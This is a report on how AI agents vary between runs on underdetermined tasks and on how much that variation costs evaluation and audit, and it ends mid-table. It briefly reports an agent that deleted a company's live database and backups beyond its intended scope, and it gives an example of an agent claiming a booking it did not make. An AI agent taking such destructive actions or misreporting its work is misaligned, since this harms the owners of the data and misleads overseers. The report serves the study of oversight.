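# Run-to-run inconsistency of AI agents on underdetermined tasks and its cost to oversight

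## What makes a task underdetermined and an agent inconsistent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and receives the result, until it stops. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. Run-to-run inconsistency means differences in steps, results or conclusions between runs of the same agent on the same task with the same settings. It matters most on underdetermined tasks, where the instruction allows more than one result. People who oversee agents usually see one or a few runs and have to judge from those how the agent behaves in general.

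### The agent loop and the role of chance

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, first combines the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and some facts about the computer into a prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens (short pieces of text, each with its own number) and feeds them to the model. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One instruction can set off hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool, and that message may be an answer or a question to the user. By then the agent may have changed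 files on the machine, and those changes are often a programming agent's main output.

A run's trajectory is everything the agent wrote, did and saw. Each round's output goes into the next round's prompt, so an early difference between two runs can affect later rounds for as long as it remains in the prompt.

Chance enters where the model writes. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has probability

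$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the model is writing a command that deletes files older than some number of days, and gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, it writes "7" in about six runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.31, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, here "7". AWS's *Request and Response*, documentation for Amazon's cloud service, describes two other settings that exclude unlikely tokens before the model picks one. top_k keeps only the K most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability.

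Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs. In *MemCode* (2026), a paper on agent memory, scores from six repeats of one test at temperature 0 spanned 0.84 percentage points, or 13 of 1,540 questions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool outputs can make two runs diverge even when token choice is deterministic. Some leading models also restrict the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. Some variation between runs is normal with such models, and users cannot simply turn it off.

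### Open tasks and underspecified instructions

Suppose an administrator tells an agent, "Free some disk space by removing old backups." The backup folder holds the last thirty nightly backups, at 4 GB each, and a 40 GB archive from the previous year, when the company changed database systems. Freeing 30 GB would be enough.

The task is underdetermined because "old" could mean more than a week or more than two weeks, and "backups" could include the archive or leave it out. Whether the task is open or underspecified depends on a fact that the administrator knows but did not type. If a second copy of the archive sits in another building, all of these readings suit the administrator equally well, and the task is open, meaning that several results would be acceptable to the person who set it. If the archive is the only copy of the old customer records, the same sentence is an underspecified instruction,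 meaning that it omits something the administrator cares about and some of its readings are wrong.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, define underdetermination formally for programming tasks. An instruction $d$ has a set of feasible readings, $\mathbb{I}(d)$, which includes the program the user intended, $P^*$. Their example is a request for a function that finds the maximum value in a list. If the list mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, the function could return the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind, or the item that comes last in alphabetical order.

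Let $A(d)$ be the readings in $\mathbb{I}(d)$ that the person would accept. A task is underdetermined when the readings in $\mathbb{I}(d)$ lead to more than one result. It is purely open when $A(d) = \mathbb{I}(d)$, and the instruction is underspecified when some readings fall outside $A(d)$. Richter and Papadakis study the strictest case, in which $A(d)$ contains only $P^*$. A task can also be partly open and partly underspecified. With a single copy of the archive, the administrator would accept either one week or two, but cares whether the archive is kept or deleted. Many real instructions are probably mixed like this.

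Which readings of a task are feasible depends on the context as well as the wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and the available context together do not single out the intended actions. An agent told to "handle" a payment request might pay it, reject it or ask what to do, but a standing rule about payments could make the instruction clear. In the disk example, a note in the backup folder reading "never delete the archive" would rule out the harmful reading, but only in runs where the agent opens the note.

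People leave different kinds of information out of instructions, and some omissions do more damage than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for underspecified instructions. It separates the information in a task into the goal, the context and the constraints, each of which can be ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal requests "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but no deliverable. Context is missing if, for example, the instructions don't say which of several data sources is authoritative, and a constraint is missing if they don't mention a ban on opening certain records.

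Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, 20,160 runs in all, and scored every run against the full original specification. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Because the scoring counted rules that the agents could not see, the 73.0-point drop measures how much less often agents kept to a rule when the instruction blurred or omitted it, not how often they disobeyed. In the disk example, the missing constraint is to keep the archive, and an agent that deletes the archive still completes the task of freeing disk space.

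Such cases also occur outside test environments. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent reportedly working on a test copy of a system deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction had not confined the agent to the test copy.

Sometimes the person who assigned a task would accept several results, but the test accepts only one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check looks in only one location. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails even if it followed the instructions.

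### Steps, products and effects

All of this concerns the instruction and the person behind it. The agent brings a probability distribution over results, $P(r \mid d)$, which comes from adding up trajectories. At round $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$ and writes or does $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid d, h_t)$; the environment then returns $o_t$ with probability $E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$. A whole trajectory $\tau$ therefore has probability

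$$P(\tau \mid d) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid d, h_t)\, E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

and $P(r \mid d)$ is the sum of $P(\tau \mid d)$ over all trajectories that end in result $r$. Many trajectories can end in the same result, so runs may vary a great deal in their steps and little or not at all in what they deliver.

Runs can be compared at three levels: the steps taken, the product delivered, and the conclusion or effect on the world. For a data analysis, the third level is what a reader concludes from the report. For the administrator's disk-space task, it is whether the disk has room and the company can still restore what it needs. Four runs of that task might go as follows.

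| Run | Steps | Product | Effect if a second copy of the archive exists | Effect if it is the only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the nightly backups and deletes those over a week old, one by one | 23 backups gone, 92 GB free | Harmless | Harmless |
| 2 | Writes a script that deletes the same files | 23 backups gone, 92 GB free | Harmless | Harmless |
| 3 | Deletes nightly backups over two weeks old | 16 backups gone, 64 GB free | Harmless | Harmless |
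| 4 | Deletes everything over a week old in the whole backup folder | 23 backups and the archive gone, 132 GB free | Harmless | Customer records lost |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in their steps. Run 3 delivers a different product, but the administrator has no reason to mind. Run 4 could use almost the same command as another run but start deleting one folder higher up, and if the archive is the only copy, that small difference destroys the records. All four runs could end with the same truthful message, "I removed the old backups and the disk has room again." A message can also be false. Anthropic's guide distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

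Experiments also show that an agent's runs can differ at one level without differing at another. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the model. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order. Failure was more common where runs differed in which tools they called or in what order. Where runs mostly agreed on these, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where they agreed less. Differences in the details passed to a tool, such as the phrasing of a search query, did not predict failure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents, but a difference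 in phrasing would still mean something very different to an overseer than a missing tool call.

How much an agent's results vary is also separate from how many readings the instruction allows. Suppose six runs in ten end with the same product as runs 1 and 2, three with that of run 3, and one with that of run 4. This agent is inconsistent, but its results are always acceptable if a second copy of the archive exists, and acceptable nine times in ten if not. An agent that behaved like run 4 every time would be perfectly consistent but, with a single copy of the archive, wrong in every run. Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when repeated runs settle on one reading of an instruction that allows several. A complete instruction does not guarantee consistency either, since an agent can carry it out correctly in one run and botch it in the next.

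### Same agent, same words

Two other kinds of variation are easy to confuse with run-to-run inconsistency. The first is variation between agents, which can differ in their harness as well as their model. Huang and colleagues found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. An experimenter who changes either the model or the harness is therefore testing a different agent, and with only one run of each agent cannot distinguish a difference between them from the variation within each.

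The second is sensitivity to rewording. Ji and colleagues kept the computer environment, tools and scoring the same and changed only the instruction, from a precise name for the object to phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. Among the runs in which the agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. This drop doesn't measure inconsistency between runs, because an agent that did the same thing every time it received a given wording could produce it.

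Run-to-run inconsistency is variation in behaviour between runs with the same agent, wording and starting state, and it complicates several jobs of oversight. Performance scoring estimates how often an agent succeeds, but an average can hide how successes are spread across tasks. As Huang and colleagues note, success in one run out of three on every task gives the same mean as success in all three runs on a third of the tasks. Behavioural evaluation tests a model's tendencies, such as refusing, deceiving or overstepping, and a tendency that appears in one run out of ten is easy to miss. Reproduction means repeating an agent's work to confirm a result or find the cause of a failure, but the second attempt may never reach the point where the first went wrong. An audit examines an agent's runs, records or results to judge whether its conduct was acceptable. An auditor who receives only the record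 of run 1 sees the agent carefully delete 23 expired files, and can't tell from that record that it deletes the archive in one run out of ten.

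## How much do agents vary from run to run?

Researchers have to run the same task many times and compare the results to find out that an agent deletes the archive in one run out of ten. They either count how many runs succeed or measure how similar the trajectories are.

### Success once, at least once or every time

Let $p_t$ be the probability that an agent succeeds at task $t$, and suppose that its runs are independent. Then pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, is simply $p_t$. For $k$ runs, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

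$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_t)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p_t^{\,k}.$$

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent handles the same refund request from $k$ customers, who all need a correct result. The gap between the two measures widens as $k$ grows. If the archive in the disk-space example is the only copy, an agent that deletes it in one run out of ten has a pass@1 of 0.9. Its pass@5 is almost exactly 1, but its pass^5 is 0.59 and its pass^20 is 0.12.

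In practice nobody knows $p_t$, so testers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the standard method considers every possible group of $k$ runs and counts the share with at least one success, or with only successes:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6.

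Two agents can have the same pass@1 and very different values for the other measures. Suppose agents A and B both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, while B always solves the same 80 tasks and never the other 20.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Tasks with both successes and failures in five runs | about 67 | 0 |

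With one run per task, the two agents get about the same score and nobody can tell them apart, but they need different oversight. Once an overseer has found the 20 tasks that B fails, a person can do those tasks instead. This doesn't work for A, which may fail any of the 100 tasks next time. But if someone can recognise a failed run, A will probably succeed on a second attempt, while B will fail again.

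Real agents fall between these extremes. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a 2026 study by Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine enterprise tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 52%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 33%. Even on the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%, which suggests that it failed largely on the same tasks each time and was closer to agent B than to agent A.

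*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a benchmark that grades the records an agent leaves behind and checks whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds in 97% of runs has only about a 54% chance of succeeding in all twenty.

### How similar are two trajectories?

Success rates don't measure how an agent reached its result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares trajectories by the mix of actions, their order and their cost.

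For the mix, they count how often each type of action occurs in a run and convert the counts into proportions. If two runs have proportions $p$ and $q$, their similarity is $1-\text{JSD}(p,q)$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of proportions with the average of the two, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\tfrac12\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}.$$

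It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common.

For the order, they use the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of actions into the other. If the lists have lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$, the similarity is

$$1-\frac{d}{\max(n_1,n_2)}.$$

Suppose one run of the disk-space task lists files, lists files again, deletes files and checks the free space, while another lists, deletes, lists and checks. Both contain two listings, one deletion and one check, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four actions, so the order score is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues average each score over all pairs of runs of a task, and then over tasks.

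The score for resource use is based on the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, divided by its mean. The score is $e$ raised to the negative of the average of these ratios, so 0.61 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean.

None of these measures covers the arguments, which are the details an agent passes to a tool. Yagubyan writes the arguments of each call as a set $F$ of name-value pairs and compares the calls that two runs make at the same step:

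$$\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{|F_1\cup F_2|}.$$

The arguments can matter most to an overseer. Suppose two runs make the same calls in the same order, including one that deletes files older than seven days. One run starts the deletion in the folder of nightly backups, and the other starts it one folder higher. Their mix and order scores are both 1, but the argument score for the deletion is 1/3, because the two calls contain three distinct pairs and share one. A search with two arguments would also score 1/3 if the runs only phrased the query differently. All of these measures count differences without accounting for the harm they could do.

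### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They set the temperature to 0, except for reasoning models, which kept their default settings. They acknowledge that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

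The study uses twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency metrics compare an agent's behavior across repeated runs under the same conditions. Robustness metrics test how it handles changes in wording, changes in tools, and tool failures. Predictability metrics check whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety metrics track how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. It excludes safety because averaging could hide rare but severe violations.

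Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's repeated runs on a task all succeed or all fail. An agent that succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs scores $(2\hat p-1)^2$. Five successes score 1, as do five failures, while a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. In the GAIA results in Princeton University's *Benchmark* listing, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly.

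An earlier version of the formula scored every task without a unanimous result as zero, so the outcome figures in the study's February 2026 preprint are too low to compare with current ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live leaderboard, uses the corrected formula. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including a file that held the correct answer alongside the question. As of late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were from the generation before GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

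The table below gives the tracker's figures for three models. The figures come from the *Benchmark* listing, Princeton University's *Provider* listing for Google, and the entry for *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
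| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5's outcome score of 0.60 on GAIA implies a lot of disagreement between runs. With five runs per task, the formula can produce that average only if between about 41% and 63% of the questions had both correct and incorrect answers.

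Rabanser and colleagues describe the trajectory results as "what but not when", meaning that agents choose similar types of action in each run but vary the order. This follows partly from the formulas, because the order score of two runs can never exceed their mix score. Suppose the longer run has $n$ actions and the two runs have $s$ actions in common, whatever their order. Turning one run into the other takes at least $n-s$ edits, so the order score is at most $s/n$. The two sets of proportions overlap by at least $s/n$, and the mix score is never lower than that overlap. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is therefore informative. For the three models in the table, the gap is 0.16 to 0.20 on GAIA and at most 0.13 on τ-bench. Differences in length also add to the gap. A run that goes through a cycle of actions twice has the same mix as a run that goes through it once, but their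 order score is 0.5.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the GAIA benchmark was 23.7 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its overall consistency was only 0.76, up from 0.72, and the order of its actions was less consistent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

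Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference arises because robustness, one component of reliability, has little room to rise, with even the lowest-ranked agent scoring 0.92. Consistency has more room to rise but is still only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-5.5 has an average accuracy of 71.1% and a consistency of 0.72, the same consistency as the agent with 16.7% accuracy.

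Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they allow that difficulty or the test procedure could also explain the difference. They call GAIA open-ended, but each question has a single correct answer, so only the method is open. The study is therefore good evidence that agents vary when they can choose their method, but only indirect evidence about tasks where they can also choose what result to aim for.

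Errors in grading and record-keeping can also look like inconsistency. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and HAL, the wider Princeton leaderboard to which the reliability tracker belongs. One general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so only about half received a score, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. Liu also found archived trajectories that listed the grader's actions as the agent's own. Storing ungraded conversations as failures could make an agent that solved a task in all five runs appear to have solved it in three. The audit doesn't establish that such errors affected the reliability scores, but those scores depend on the same kinds of records.

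### Tools and their arguments

Yagubyan's study of office tasks started from the hypothesis that agents vary less from run to run in which tools they call, and in what order, than in the arguments they pass to those tools. The reasoning was that training examples give a clear signal about the right procedure, while the details differ from one example to the next. All six models in the main analysis ran at temperature 1.

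The hypothesis held. Average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, and the sequence scored higher for every model. GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent on both measures, with 0.92 and 0.81. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest sequence score, 0.71, and produced an average of 3.3 different tool sequences in ten runs of a task. The other models averaged between 1.6 and 2.2.

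The true gap is probably smaller than the difference between 0.87 and 0.69, because the argument measure is stricter. Two calls that agree on half of their arguments score 1/3 rather than 1/2, so an average of 0.69 could mean agreement on anywhere from 69% to 82% of the arguments. Runs that call different tools at the same step also score zero for arguments at that step, so some disagreements about tools lower both scores. The measure also requires an exact match, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different even if the contact search treats them as the same name.

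Yagubyan's sequence score uses the same formula as the Princeton order score, and 0.87 is higher than any order score in the table above, even though the Princeton researchers used temperature 0 rather than 1 where they could. The most likely explanation is that Yagubyan's tasks were short, with an average of about three tool calls even for the hard ones, and the agents had only ten tools. The short tasks also help explain why 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps.

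Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately ambiguous, such as a request for help in preparing for the next day's meetings. On these tasks, sequence similarity averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the others, and argument similarity averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72. Llama's sequence score fell to 0.54 on the ambiguous tasks, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed above 0.80. Four tasks are too few to show how much ambiguity matters in general, but the result fits the expectation that agents vary more when an instruction leaves more for them to decide.

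### Easy questions, right every time

A model can also be inconsistent without using tools or taking a long sequence of actions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The model answers each question in a single reply, so the results reflect the model alone and not a harness or tools.

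The exam's questions come in 136 families of four closely related prompts. It scores repeated attempts with pass@4 (at least one of four is correct) and pass^4 (all four are correct), and a "family" version of each extends the test to the related prompts. The best five of the 18 models reached 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

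A model can lose this much without being especially erratic, because four independent answers that are each 96% to 98% likely to be right are all right only 85% to 92% of the time. The family score also combines run-to-run inconsistency with sensitivity to the question. A model that always answers three of the prompts correctly and always gets the fourth wrong fails the family, even though it is perfectly consistent on each prompt.

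The percentages are error rates for questions selected because models slip on them, not for easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried candidate questions on five models, four times each, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. Most of the remaining failures involved images, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text. An agent that works mainly with files and commands would meet fewer questions with images.

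## Why do runs diverge, and why more when a task leaves room for choice?

Two runs of the same task start from the same prompt, so at first the model computes the same probabilities in both. The runs stay identical until the software picks a different token in one of them, which can happen even at temperature 0 because of tiny rounding differences in the model's arithmetic. From then on, the model computes each run's probabilities from a different history.

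In a chatbot, the difference can spread only through the model's own text, but an agent also acts on that text and reads the results. Suppose one run of the disk-space task begins by listing the folder of nightly backups, and another the folder above it. The first run gets back thirty file names. The second also gets the archive and the note reading "never delete the archive". The model and the computer are the same in both runs, but the runs now choose what to delete based on different facts. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) calls the tool loop an amplifier of variation because one different tool call redirects the rest of the run.

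*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one case from the first different token to the final result. The model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole folder and saw more of the code. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file, and the second run solved the task.

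Two runs can't establish that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. The failed run still searched the right file, and the mistake that made it fail came later. To test the effect of the wording, one would return to token 94, continue many times from each version and compare the success rates. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) uses this kind of test to find the tokens that matter in a model's reasoning. It also shows why a model's uncertainty about a token is, by itself, a poor guide to whether that token matters. A model may be uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", even though nothing later depends on the choice. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) likewise hypothesizes that most of the likely substitutions change only the surface of a text, while a few change its outcome.

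*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of a token that does matter. A small Llama model was solving a school math problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", its most likely next token was a comma, and the resulting solution left out the host. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, included the host and got the right answer. "Invited" was already among the model's top three tokens, so ordinary random sampling could sometimes have picked it too.

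An agent may not recover from a wrong action. Aman Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The search tools returned the same output for the same query, yet Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3. On about half of the questions, Llama's runs first took different actions at the second step, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta attributes many wrong answers to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a bad path.

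### Near-ties and missing corrections

Runs diverge more when a task leaves room for choice because there are more points at which several continuations are about equally likely. Such a task also lacks the signals that would bring diverging runs back to the same result.

When the task is to count the lines in a file, the right answer should get nearly all the probability. When the task is to write a suitable summary, many good openings share the probability. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in the word pairs models write. On tightly constrained tasks, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, a small set of word pairs covers most of the output. In creative writing, the output is more varied than the input.

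A measure called the branching factor expresses how many continuations are realistically available at each token. It is the exponential of the average entropy,

$$B=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_i p_{t,i}\ln p_{t,i}\Big),$$

where $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $t$. An even choice between two tokens gives 2, an 80/20 choice gives 1.65, and a 95/5 choice gives 1.22. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the training that makes a model helpful and safe typically divides its branching factor by two to five. At the start of a reply it can fall from 12 to 1.2. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which measured Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, also found that the branching factor shrinks as a text gets longer. Near-ties are therefore fairly rare in a finished model. But an agent may write thousands of tokens, so even a small share of near-ties gives its runs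 many chances to part. Tool outputs probably create new ones, since they bring in information that the model could not have predicted.

Runs that diverge can still reach the same result if something corrects them. An agent whose program fails a test can use the error message to revise the program until it passes. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports this kind of correction on a set of chip-design tasks. On one task, a small processor, no attempt passed without feedback from the automatic checker. With feedback available, 35 of 80 attempts passed, and all 35 had used it, typically to fix one compile error after another. The corrections led those runs to a working design, but the other 45 attempts failed, so results varied more than they did without feedback, when every attempt failed. The 80 attempts were not identical runs, because they also used different written guidance.

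The disk-space task has no such checker. The agent gets no error message if it keeps two weeks of backups instead of one, or if it deletes the archive. This is harmless on an open task, because both results are acceptable. But when the instruction is underspecified, the agent can't tell from the lack of an error whether it guessed right.

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Achint Mehta, 2026), agents built a web application for team meetings from a specification that detailed its functions but left the styling largely to them. In seven runs under identical conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 on the functions, while the code that controls the application's appearance ranged from 41 to 626 lines. Part of this contrast comes from the measurements, because a score capped at 42 has less room to vary than a line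 count, and the evaluator reported each functional fault to the agent and gave partial credit for repairs. Still, the proposed mechanism is at work here, since the functions had a specification and an evaluator that reported faults, and the styling had neither.

Room for choice doesn't always produce this much variation. The newer Opus 4.7 wrote between 273 and 395 lines of styling code in six runs at the same effort setting, although its functional scores varied from 39 to 42. At a higher effort setting, all six runs scored 42, but the styling code ranged from 174 to 468 lines. More reasoning evidently made the runs more consistent in what the specification required, but not in what it left open.

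Feedback also has less effect when it never indicates that the work is finished. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. The agents could change almost anything in the training code and score up to 40 versions on a set of test flights, but no particular score counted as success. The researchers ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each, and measured quality by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the data rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Retraining the same program changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases they checked, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents had written. The experiment shows how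 much results can vary on an open task, but because it had no closed task for comparison, it does not show how much of that variation the openness caused.

### How forks multiply

A fork is a point in a task where two or more mutually exclusive choices are defensible. The choice of cut-off date in the disk-space task is a fork. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that an analyst with a fixed dataset and question still has many defensible decisions to make. If an agent chooses option $i$ at a fork with probability $p_i$, two runs make the same choice with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. For an 80/20 fork, that is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If a task has ten such forks and the choices are independent, two runs agree at all ten with probability $0.68^{10}$, or about 2%.

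| Odds at each fork | Two runs agree at one fork | Two runs agree at all ten | Average number of forks where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 2% | 3.2 |
| 95/5 | 90.5% | 37% | 0.95 |
| 99/1 | 98% | 82% | 0.2 |

An agent can have a clear preference at every decision and still almost never repeat a whole run. Even if it picks its preferred option 95% of the time, most pairs of runs differ in at least one decision.

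The calculation assumes that the choice at one fork doesn't change the odds at the others, and that both runs meet the same ten forks. Real runs break both assumptions because each choice becomes part of the history that later choices depend on. Choices are often correlated. If the first choice made the other nine more predictable, at 95/5 instead of 80/20, two runs would agree at all ten about 28% of the time. If it settled the other nine completely, they would agree at all ten 68% of the time. This is the maximum, because it is the chance that they agree at the first fork. A choice can also remove a fork or create a new one. For example, an agent that never looks outside the folder of nightly backups never has to decide what to do with the archive.

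The percentages also describe agreement on choices, not on results, which can be the same even where the choices differ.

### Where a document-search agent's runs part

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), researchers at Adobe, looked for the points where runs diverge in an agent already in use. The agent answers questions about product documentation, deciding what to search for, how many searches to make at once and when to stop. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 739 questions, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question had a known page that answers it.

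The agent found the right page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. In an average run, it found the page for 61.5%. For 18.5% of the questions, about 137 of them, it found the page in some runs but not others. These figures imply that it found the page in roughly 57% of runs on those questions, so a single test of each would be little better than tossing a coin. Finding the page is only a proxy for answering correctly, because another page may contain the same information and an agent can misread the right one.

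To find where runs diverge, Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs of the same question, 45 pairs per question. They used a language model to judge whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing. In 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, the answers differed in meaning. For each of these pairs, the researchers lined up the two records and noted the first difference.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
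|---|---|
| Tools or document collections chosen | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| *of which: number of searches in the first round* | *20.1%* |
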